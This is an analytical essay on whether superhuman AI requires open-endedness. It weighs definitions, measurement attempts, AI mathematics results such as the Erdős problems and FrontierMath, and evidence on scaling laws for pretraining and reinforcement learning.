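They mention two further complications. Developers retrain models on new data, some of it from the models' own conversations, so the data is not really fixed. A model's output also depends on its context, which could in principle let it recombine ideas endlessly if something outside the model checked the results. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI*, a 2025 paper that adopts the same definition, places current systems on a continuum from static models to fully open-ended agents, with language models with added memory somewhere in between. A continuum seems more realistic than a yes-or-no verdict, but the formulas don't provide one.

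### Earlier definitions

Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, asked what a simulated world needs if evolution in it is never to run dry. They proposed four conditions:

1. Individuals must meet some minimal but non-trivial criterion before they can reproduce.
2. The evolution of new individuals must create new ways of meeting that criterion.
3. Individuals must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world.
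4. Nothing in the way the simulation represents individuals should limit their size and complexity.

Soros and Stanley built Chromaria, a world of coloured creatures, to test their four conditions for open-ended evolution. Each creature has to find a place whose colours match its own, and it can reproduce only if it settles there. Settled creatures become part of the scenery, so a new colour creates places for later creatures to settle. When Soros and Stanley removed one of the conditions, evolution in Chromaria stagnated. They presented the conditions as hypotheses and left open whether meeting all four would be enough.

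Hughes and colleagues see learnability as a generalisation of the minimal criterion, and novelty as analogous to the second and fourth conditions. The analogy is loose because the 2014 conditions describe how a system works, while the 2024 definition describes only what an observer sees. The newer definition therefore applies to far more than evolution, but it also lets a coin pass. A counter on a line does not reproduce or make decisions, so it would fail the 2014 conditions.

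The definition most similar to the 2024 one comes from Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*. They call a process open-ended if, for any time *t*, it produces something at a later time *t′* that the observer considers new. Such a process must produce infinitely many distinct things, because however many it has produced, another will follow.

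Sigaud and colleagues found two trivial processes that pass their own test. In one, an agent's goal is to count to ever higher numbers. In the other, a robot's goal is to move at ever higher speeds that approach its maximum without reaching it. The 2024 definition excludes both for any observer who works out the pattern, because that observer can then predict every later number or speed perfectly. Sigaud and colleagues suggested two ways to change their own test to exclude such cases. The observer could count only substantial or interesting differences as new, though someone would still have to decide which differences are interesting. Alternatively, the test could require a process to keep inventing new kinds of goals as well as new goals.

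### Attempts to measure it

To test the 2024 definition directly, an experimenter would fill in a table of losses like the one above. They would show observers the first *t* artifacts, ask them to predict later ones, and repeat this for many values of *t* and *T*. Hughes and colleagues suggest using human judges, language models or a learning algorithm as the observer. But no finite table can establish a claim about all future artifacts. Sigaud and colleagues made the same point about their own definition, which would require waiting forever to confirm.

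Most measurements of open-endedness cover only novelty. In *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024) searched for simulated worlds that keep looking new. They used CLIP, a neural network trained on images and their captions, to turn each frame of a simulation into a list of numbers, which they compared with those of all earlier frames. A world scores well if its frames are quite different from even the most similar earlier ones. The search found cellular automata (grids of cells that follow simple rules) that Kumar and colleagues consider open-ended, like Conway's Game of Life.

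In this method, CLIP replaces the human observer. Television static would probably score badly, because CLIP is likely to represent all frames of static similarly. But the score has no term for learnability, so a simulation that moved aimlessly from one unfamiliar image to the next would score well. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) used a similar score and had a language model propose a new target for the simulation in each round. This raised the score by only 0.009 ± 0.004.

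A system can also score highly on novelty without becoming more capable. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (2022) gives the example of an agent whose memory grows as it faces an endless series of new mazes, but which never learns to do anything except solve mazes. Counting the tasks on which the agent improves does not avoid this problem, since the agent may struggle with each new maze before solving it, and each maze would then count as an improvement.

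*Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) reports a similar gap between novelty and value. It measured how far language-model agents' solutions to machine learning problems differed from human ones. 92 attempts produced solutions in the top fifth for novelty but the bottom fifth for impact. When agents refined a novel approach, its novelty fell in 53.8% of cases, and the median change in impact was zero.

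Some researchers doubt that a fixed score can work, because an open-ended system may produce kinds of novelty that the score's designers did not foresee. *TerraLingua* (2026) therefore uses a language model as an observer. In its simulated world, language-model agents search for food, have limited lifespans and leave written notes for others to read and revise. The observer studies the records afterwards and traces which notes grew out of which. In one run, notes about first meetings led to proposals for cooperation and then to a detailed scheme for sharing energy. The agents can't tailor their behaviour to the observer, because they never see its judgements. However, the observer applies categories and rating scales that the researchers fixed after some early runs, so it may still miss kinds of novelty they did not foresee.

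*Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) goes further and endorses Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham's view that researchers should study the mechanisms behind open-endedness instead of just quantifying it. Hughes and colleagues explicitly disagree with Stepney and Hickinbotham and think measurement is both possible and important. The coin example partly supports the sceptics, since its losses are identical to those in the table and an observer can tell there is nothing to discover only by knowing how the system works.

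## Whether superhuman intelligence requires open-endedness

The claim that superhuman AI must be open-ended could be true even if the formal definition needs repair, because the argument for it relies mostly on the informal idea of a system that keeps making discoveries people can learn from. Hughes and colleagues do not number their premises, but their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An ASI does a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match.
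2. To do that, it has to create knowledge that humans don't yet have.
3. Creating such knowledge without end is open-endedness, so an ASI must be open-ended.
4. A model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended.
5. Nobody is likely to find an efficient way to collect, in advance, a dataset that would teach a model to be open-ended.
6. So developers must add open-ended methods to pretrained models.

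Hughes and colleagues take their inspiration from science, in which people propose explanations, test them against evidence and add those that survive to shared knowledge. They think an ASI will have to do the same. They argue mainly that open-endedness is necessary for ASI, but they also expect the fastest path to ASI to combine pretrained models with open-ended algorithms.

### How much novelty an ASI needs

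Some superhuman performance requires no new knowledge. A pocket calculator multiplies better than any person without discovering anything. A system that translated, drafted contracts and diagnosed illnesses more accurately than the best specialists would beat humans at many tasks, perhaps using only what humans already know. But a wide range of tasks seems to include research and invention, and it seems that no system could outdo the best scientists at science without finding things they have missed. The premise therefore depends on which tasks are counted. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives a more demanding description of ASI, as a system more capable than large organisations of people. The premise is safer under that description because many such organisations exist to produce new knowledge.

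The words "without end" are harder to defend. Suppose that in 2035 a system outperforms every human at every task, including research. Its developers then stop training it, and after ten years of making discoveries it stops making them. It was still an ASI in 2035. A system might need endless novelty to stay ahead of people who keep learning, but not to get ahead of them.

Hughes and colleagues could instead use their finite version of open-endedness, which requires novelty only up to some time horizon. The system in the example would then qualify as open-ended for ten years. But a defender of scaling can accept that an ASI must produce new knowledge for a while, so this weaker claim conflicts with scaling only if there is some reason to think that scaled systems stop producing new knowledge too early.

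Requiring that humans can learn from the output causes a separate problem, because an ASI might make discoveries that no human could follow. Such an ASI would be superhuman but not open-ended for human observers. Hughes and colleagues accept that it would not be open-ended for them, and answer that we should not build such a system because people could neither oversee it nor use its discoveries. That is sensible advice, but it doesn't show that every possible ASI must be open-ended. They could choose a cleverer observer, such as the ASI itself, but they would have to give up their preference for human observers.

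### The finished system and its training

The claim that superhuman intelligence requires open-endedness is about the finished system, while the recommendation to add open-ended methods is about how to build it. Open-ended training can produce a superhuman system that doesn't keep improving, as AlphaGo shows. AlphaGo counts as open-ended because of the successive versions that appeared during training, but only the last version remains once training stops. That version still plays Go better than any human, but an expert who studied its games for years would never face a stronger one.

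The same might happen with a general system. Open-endedness would then be useful or even essential in training, without being a property of the ASI. A defender of the thesis could point out that the rules of Go never change, whereas a general system has to keep learning to cope with new technologies, laws and scientific results. This is plausible, but it is an argument for continual learning rather than open-endedness, because a system could keep up with a changing world without inventing anything.

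If self-play in Go counts as open-ended, reinforcement learning on language models probably does too. An observer who compares versions of the model saved every few days will see it acquire new abilities, much as a human observer saw AlphaGo acquire new strategies. AdA, the agent that Hughes and colleagues count as open-ended for about a month, also had a fixed set of tasks, with 25 billion variants. By that standard, training on a large collection of mathematics and programming problems is open-ended until the model has learned all it can from them. Hughes and colleagues also put reinforcement learning first among their four suggested routes, ahead of self-improvement, task generation and evolutionary search. They object only to training on feedback collected beforehand, such as stored human ratings.

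On this reading, the thesis largely describes what companies already do. People still disagree about whether humans or machines can keep supplying new tasks when the model exhausts the old ones. Genewein and colleagues, who also work mostly at Google DeepMind, write that training on data which models generate by acting, in simulations and in the real world, may overcome a shortage of good data "relatively smoothly". They list scaling as one of four possible pathways from human-level AI to ASI, along with new paradigms, large groups of agents and recursive improvement, and they stress that several could operate at once. Hughes and colleagues presented self-generated experience in 2024 as something to add to scaling, but by 2026 Genewein and colleagues were treating it as a way for scaling to continue.

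### What a fixed dataset can teach

Someone can know a set of facts without knowing everything that follows from them. The premise about fixed data overlooks this, because it assumes that an observer who has learned everything in the dataset has nothing left to learn from the model. A person given only a dictionary and a crossword that nobody has solved may well finish it without learning a new word. A model with fixed weights can likewise reason for hours and reach a conclusion that surprises people who have read everything in its training data.

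Hughes and colleagues partly concede this by making an exception for a model that recombines ideas in its context while something outside the model checks the results. They discuss the exception only briefly, but it is important because computers can often check results in mathematics and programming.

They argue against collecting the right dataset in advance because people seldom record how ideas develop. A published proof, for example, usually leaves out the failed attempts that came before it. They expect much of the data that any future ASI learns from to come from the system's own activity.

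A defender of scaling can agree with nearly all of this. If pretraining gives a model a rough idea of how people make discoveries, reinforcement learning may be able to improve that idea, so the dataset doesn't have to teach the whole skill. The premise therefore counts strongly against pretraining alone and much less against the pipelines that companies use in 2026.

Retraining on newer data weakens the premise further. For example, if a model proves an open conjecture and mathematicians publish the proof, a later model may learn from it. Hughes and colleagues anticipated this objection and took it as support, since they want models to learn from a growing body of new results. With retraining, the data is fixed for each model but not for the industry. However, people still choose many of the problems, check the answers and decide what is worth keeping. The system made up of the company,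 its models and the mathematicians who read their output may well be open-ended, but mathematics was already open-ended before computers existed.

### The forecast of a plateau

In 2024 Hughes and colleagues predicted that the trend of improving models by scaling alone on passive data "will soon plateau, and it will not be enough to reach ASI". They didn't say how soon. They were optimistic about the alternative, and thought only a few steps might remain before pretrained models became open-ended.

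The forecast is hard to test because companies stopped relying on passive data alone and turned increasingly to post-training. Benchmark scores have continued to rise, but the forecast did not rule that out for models trained with reinforcement learning. The change of method fits the forecast but doesn't confirm it, because companies may have turned to reinforcement learning for more improvement per dollar, even if pretraining was still helping. To settle the matter, someone would have to spend a comparable sum on pretraining alone and publish the results.

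Hughes and colleagues also wrote that narrow tasks, such as those that require planning, expose the limits of a language model's ability to produce solutions that are both new and correct. That claim has held up less well. Mathematics is a good test of it because an open problem has no known answer to copy and a computer can verify a proof.

### The Erdős problems

Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of mathematical problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues them on a website, and 652 were still open in August 2026. Erdős's problems vary enormously in importance. Some occupied whole fields for decades, while others were obscure and turned out to need only a small change to a known technique.

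The first big claim about AI solving these problems was wrong. In October 2025 Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found published solutions that Bloom had missed. The episode shows how much a judgement of novelty depends on what the observer already knows.

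Later results were real. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, one of the most famous problems on the list. In August OpenAI published ten more results in mathematics and computer science. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* noted that the company had also tried other major problems without success and had not disclosed how many. Without that number, outsiders could not tell how often the model succeeded.

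*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a test that avoids this difficulty. Bloom chose 68 open conjectures that he considered especially interesting and hard, each worth a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved it. Five frontier models each got one attempt at every conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. They had software tools and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, but no internet access or human guidance. To succeed, a model had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

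GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that had not yet been released, solved two of the 68. The other four models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets, and it solved three more:

| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
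| 74 | Colouring networks that are nearly two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Prime factors of sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Trees inside networks with many links | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How many links a network can have while avoiding a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 concerns sets of *n* positive whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 works because all sixteen sums are different. The set 3, 5, 6, 7 also works, and its largest number is smaller. In 1931, when he was 18, Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The powers of two give a fraction of 1/2, the second set gives 7/16, and mathematicians had brought it down to about 0.22. Astra proved that the fraction can be as small as you like, so the conjecture is false.

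This is new knowledge by any ordinary standard, and Astra reached it without a person steering the search. People chose the conjectures, checked that they were translated correctly into Lean and built the software in which the model worked. It is less clear how original the ideas are. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a small change to existing methods may resolve even a famous problem, and that experts need time to recognise a significant new idea. But after a quick look, they found three distinct arguments among Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 and three among its four proofs of problem 126, so the model was not simply retrieving a single stored argument.

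Some evidence also suggests that mathematicians can learn from these results. While trying to understand the disproof of problem 1, Bloom recast it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, and found this version more natural. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported that the disproof of the unit distance conjecture had already inspired further work.

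The successes were uncommon and expensive. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the five solutions took over $220,000 of computing across all attempts, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. The test may underestimate the models, because a correct argument counts only if the model writes it in Lean. The original disproof of the unit distance conjecture was 18 pages long, but the Lean version needed 1.2 million lines, mostly because the disproof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet written in Lean.

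### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model and grouped them into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. The average result took as much computation as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The claimed results include proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about which approximate answers computers can find quickly, and of a weak version of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers.

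About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's AI-generated mathematics papers have computer-checked Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reported that a company representative put the share published without full verification at about 50%. Even when a result has a Lean proof, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) explained in its coverage of the August results.

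The first corrections came within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. It also revised fourteen others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reported that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, had looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. He found seven relevant and only one formally verified. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

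Even if many of the unverified proofs fail, the verified ones would still be a very large body of new mathematics from a single model. That is strong evidence that language models can do more than repeat what people have written, but weaker evidence of open-endedness, partly because some of the manuscripts are so hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician described a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". If experts can't learn from a proof, it fails the learnability condition for them, however new and correct it is.

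A badly written proof may still contain mathematics that people can understand, however. Bloom's work on problem 1 suggests that people can sometimes turn a machine's proof into something they understand, and OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops on the new results. But if an expert needs weeks to understand a proof that a model found in three hours, human understanding may fall further behind with each release. Hughes and colleagues had similarly warned that an open-ended system free to explore all of mathematics might end up pursuing obscure theorems, and that people would need ways to steer it towards what they find interesting.

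### Who sets the problems

Solving problems set by others is only part of discovery. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their test does not measure the ability to find good problems, which is the harder part in much of mathematics. Many researchers in the field also consider this ability the strongest form of open-endedness, since a system that only solves problems will stop when people run out of problems to give it.

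OpenAI's release may contain some evidence on this, but the company has not disclosed enough for anyone to judge. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, because they were so specific or contrary to what experts believed. Infobae reported that these mathematicians suggested the model itself had posed them, and that OpenAI had not answered a question from *Scientific American* about it. When the company stated that it had set the model about 4,000 problems, it didn't say who wrote them, and it hasn't published the prompts. If the model did write some of the questions and mathematicians come to value them, that would be better evidence of open-endedness than any number of solutions to Erdős problems.

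The results also come from mathematics, where checking is unusually easy. A computer can reject a faulty proof in minutes, whereas a biologist may need months to find out that a hypothesis is wrong. The argument that superhuman intelligence requires open-endedness concerns a wide range of tasks, so success in mathematics is weak evidence that scaled systems can produce new knowledge in fields where results come slowly or are ambiguous.

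The results also don't show that the novelty would continue. Of the 63 conjectures Astra never solved, it completed two to five attempts on each of 56, for 172 attempts in total. It had apparently found most of what it could on this list at these budgets. But Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 conjectures on the list had solutions by 29 October, many of them from OpenAI's October release. Another model had by then solved conjectures that Astra had not.

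This is what we would expect if a single model eventually stops producing new results but its successors can produce more. It doesn't explain why the successor did better. OpenAI may have scaled up the same training with more computation and more problems written by people, or given the model more time on each conjecture. Those explanations would favour scaling. If the new model improved by generating its own problems and learning from its solutions, Hughes and colleagues would have a strong case that open-ended training made the difference.

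## Whether scaled pretraining and reinforcement learning suffice

In its strongest reasonable form, the sufficiency claim is that pretraining followed by reinforcement learning will reach general AI without another invention as important as the transformer, provided developers keep adding compute, data and training tasks. This allows for ordinary engineering. A stricter version, in which developers keep the 2026 training recipe unchanged and only buy more chips, would be easier to test, but no major laboratory works that way.

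Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is probably the claim's most prominent defender. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, he said he still held a view he had named the "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" in 2017. On this view, clever techniques matter little compared with a few basic inputs, such as the amount of compute, the quantity and breadth of the data, and an objective that keeps working at scale. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If so, each equal increase in intelligence requires multiplying those resources by the same factor. Both men's companies raise money based on these expectations.

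Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, rejects the claim that scaling pretraining and reinforcement learning is enough. He describes it as a bet that the structure of general intelligence is latent in large, varied datasets and that a big enough model will extract it. That description fits pretraining better than reinforcement learning, where a model can find things that are in no dataset. Kriuk objects that scale makes a model broader without letting it change its own structure, so a transformer remains a transformer even when a decision tree would suit the problem better. A defender of scaling could answer that the model can write and run a program that builds the decision tree.

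### The pretraining law

The case for scaling began with formulas that predict how good a model will be from the resources spent on it. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models of different sizes and fitted this scaling law:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The loss measures how badly, on average, the model predicts the next token. E is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the loss added by having a finite model and finite data. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

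Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training data. Its two penalties are:

- 406.4 ÷ (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 = 406.4 ÷ 4,868 = 0.083
- 410.7 ÷ (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 410.7 ÷ 2,517 = 0.163

Chinchilla's predicted loss is therefore 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.937. The table compares this with the predicted losses for Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, and a hypothetical model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters (N) and training tokens (D). Training takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP.

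| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| Ten times Chinchilla | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.814 |

Gopher was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Chinchilla used similar compute to train a smaller model on more data, and it beat Gopher on most tests, so the formula was useful for designing models as well as for prediction. Returns diminish quickly. In the last row, a hundred times more compute halves the removable part of the loss, from 0.247 to 0.124.

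The 2022 fit turned out to be faulty. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) reconstructed the data from one of the original charts and got different values, including a loss floor of 1.82 instead of 1.69. With the new values, the same hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 0.088 instead of 0.123. The paper also showed that the original error margins were far too narrow. The reanalysis left the general shape of the law intact, but its constants are specific to the data and methods of the time, so the 2022 numbers are not a reliable basis for forecasting a 2026 model.

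A lower loss also doesn't correspond directly to a specific ability, so no one can tell from a loss of 1.814 whether a model can prove a theorem. Genewein and colleagues consider scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range, but they note cases where simple versions fail. As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that more pretraining compute was still improving models. This is evidence against a complete plateau in pretraining, but it doesn't show how much compute each further improvement requires.

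### Where reinforcement learning levels off

For reinforcement learning, developers long had no comparable formula. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for one. (A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour.) They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers, and measured how often it solved 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. Its success rate R followed an S-shaped curve as compute C increased:

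R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B the steepness of the climb. (A and B here are unrelated to the constants in the pretraining law.) Suppose a model has a starting rate of 30%, a ceiling of 61%, a C_mid of 2,000 GPU-hours and a B of 1. It reaches 45.5% after 2,000 GPU-hours, 54.8% after 8,000, 59.2% after 32,000 and 60.5% after 128,000. The first fourfold increase in compute adds about nine points, and the third adds about one.

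The 61% ceiling in this example is Khatri and colleagues' estimate for their own recipe, ScaleRL; the other numbers are invented. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a long run, extended it to 100,000, and found that the real results followed it closely. This makes reinforcement learning more predictable, but the predicted performance levels off as compute grows.

That ceiling depends on choices that people make. In one comparison, doing the arithmetic in the model's final layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. The formula that turns scores into weight changes also mattered, and some methods that looked better at small scale fell behind at large scale. However, once Khatri and colleagues had combined the best choices, undoing any single one usually left the ceiling about the same and mainly slowed progress toward it. ScaleRL consists entirely of existing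 methods that they selected through many experiments, which is the kind of outer loop that human researchers have always run.

Scale also raises the performance ceiling. A larger model from Meta surpassed the smaller model's final performance using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Letting the model write longer chains of reasoning slowed its early progress but raised its ceiling.

The curves are weaker evidence about the limits of reinforcement learning than they seem. Khatri and colleagues added compute by training repeatedly on the same collection of roughly 52,000 problems, and they tested on problems from that collection. A model that levels off under those conditions has learned what it can from this set of problems. A company that can find new problems can start again with those and a bigger model. The study shows that adding compute soon stops helping when the model and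 the set of problems stay the same, which is consistent with the claim that scaled pretraining and reinforcement learning suffice.

A more serious difficulty is that developers can't keep increasing reinforcement learning as quickly as they have. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early Chinese reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. From that level, a developer can increase reinforcement learning 27-fold before it uses as much compute as pretraining. OpenAI increased it more than tenfold between two successive models, o1 and o3. Once reinforcement learning matches pretraining, it can't grow much faster than the whole training budget. The philosopher Toby Ord made this point in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) and concluded that some of the rapid gains since late 2024 came from an increase that can't be repeated.

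Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more problems when each was given hundreds of attempts. This suggests that training mainly made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already produce occasionally. Another 2025 project, ProRL, trained a small model for 16,000 GPU-hours and reported solutions that the base model didn't find even with many attempts. The results may differ because of how long the training lasted, and both experiments are small by 2026 standards.

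### The record up to late 2026

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score. It estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model, so models given different tests can be compared on one scale. According to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra, the best score rose by 16.5 points in 21 months, from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024. It rose by nearly 25 points in the next 21 months, to 167 for Astra in September 2026. Progress on this measure therefore sped up while reinforcement learning was growing quickly. The units are arbitrary, though, and nobody knows which score would correspond to general AI.

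FrontierMath Tier 4 contains research-level mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5%. In June 2026 Epoch AI replaced it with a corrected set of 43, after an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set in September. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reported that Astra then solved the one problem that no AI had managed, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The 2025 and 2026 scores aren't strictly comparable because the problems changed, but the corrections can't account for a rise of more than 90 points in fourteen months. Another caveat is that OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems.

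ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out, and humans can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.50% around the test's release in March 2026 and 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July. A model plays through a harness, the software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and controls how much of the history it can see. On 3 September, the foundation reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for all companies' models, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context.

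Only the first score is suitable for comparing models. Still, the rise from under 1% to 62.7% in six months is hard to explain if these systems only retrieve what they have memorised, because a game with undisclosed rules has no stored answer. The games are a weaker test of general intelligence, because they are short and give clear feedback. The foundation said it wasn't claiming Astra was general AI. Performance elsewhere was more uneven. Bengio and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that leading systems still had trouble counting objects in an image and recovering from basic errors in long tasks.

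### How much of the progress was compute

None of these scores shows that scaling caused the improvement, because the companies changed their methods as well as their budgets. Genewein and colleagues divide the roughly tenfold annual growth in effective compute into three factors: computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, hardware investment about 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency about 3-fold. On a logarithmic scale, better algorithms account for about 45% of this growth, more investment for 38% and better hardware for 17%. They also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, which would raise its share to 58%.

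On the lower estimate, adding chips without improving the algorithms would have taken about eighteen years to produce ten years' worth of progress. This counts against the strict version of the sufficiency claim but is compatible with the looser one. People made most of the algorithmic gains, so those gains don't support the view that an AI-generating algorithm would be faster.

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues studied more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, but that growth in compute contributed more to the overall improvement than better algorithms did. Their estimate implied a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over those years. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the inventions responsible.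 By removing the main inventions one at a time from small models, they could explain less than a tenfold gain, and inventions they found in other papers added less than another tenfold.

Most of the missing gain came from the transformer. Its advantage over the recurrent networks it replaced grows with scale, from modest in small experiments to enormous in large ones. Including this effect, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of about 6,900-fold. They extrapolated from small models to large ones, so the transformer's exact share is uncertain. But the result conflicts with the view of Genewein and colleagues that the improvements came largely from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs.

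The disagreement matters for the sufficiency claim because that claim assumes there will be no further invention as important as the transformer. If small changes produced most of the past progress, developers can expect to keep finding them. If a single architecture produced most of it, progress without another such discovery may depend more heavily on compute than the threefold figure suggests. Proponents of scaling can reply that the transformer is already part of the training pipeline and that its advantage still grows as models get larger. Proponents of automated architecture search will take the same result as a measure of how much another good architecture would help.

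The effect of better training tasks is harder to isolate, because published estimates usually count better data as part of algorithmic efficiency and companies don't disclose which problems they train on. Astra's mathematics scores might come as much from a larger and better collection of problems as from compute. Only the two ARC-AGI-3 results come close to a controlled comparison, because both used the same model. Software written around that model added 37 points without further training.

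### Sutskever's and LeCun's doubts

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was one of the people most responsible for its bet on scaling, now runs a rival company, Safe Superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research, only with bigger computers. He doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything, and he expected current methods to keep improving for some time and then peter out.

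Sutskever's main reason was that models generalise much worse than people. A model may do brilliantly in a programming contest, yet when asked to fix a bug it may introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. He compared such a model to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorised every technique. He thought a student who did nearly as well after 100 hours would probably have the better career. He suspected that companies make the problem worse by choosing training tasks that resemble the tests used to evaluate models.

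Supporters of scaling can answer that the final ability is what matters, however much practice it took. A system that has practised everything is useful even if it learns slowly. They can also point out that scores on ARC-AGI-3, which was meant to test how players cope with unfamiliar rules, rose very quickly after Sutskever spoke. This reply is good for tasks that companies can train a system on, or that resemble such tasks. It is less convincing for jobs where most of what matters is specific to one workplace and changes every month.

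Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, goes further and calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as quoted in Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He thinks that text contains too little about the physical world and that an intelligent system needs an internal model to predict the effects of its actions. He has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text. Defenders of scaling reply that the pipeline isn't limited to text. Developers already pretrain on images, audio and video, and they can apply reinforcement learning to robots. It is unclear whether this will work as well as it did for language, and none of the three measures above involves a physical task.

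LeCun has also argued that small errors ruin long answers. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets all *k* steps right with probability *p*^*k*. *Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) applies the same formula to software agents that use unreliable websites. Suppose an agent has to complete six steps: find a supplier, compare prices, ask a question, negotiate, pay and check the delivery. If each step works 90% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 53% of the time.

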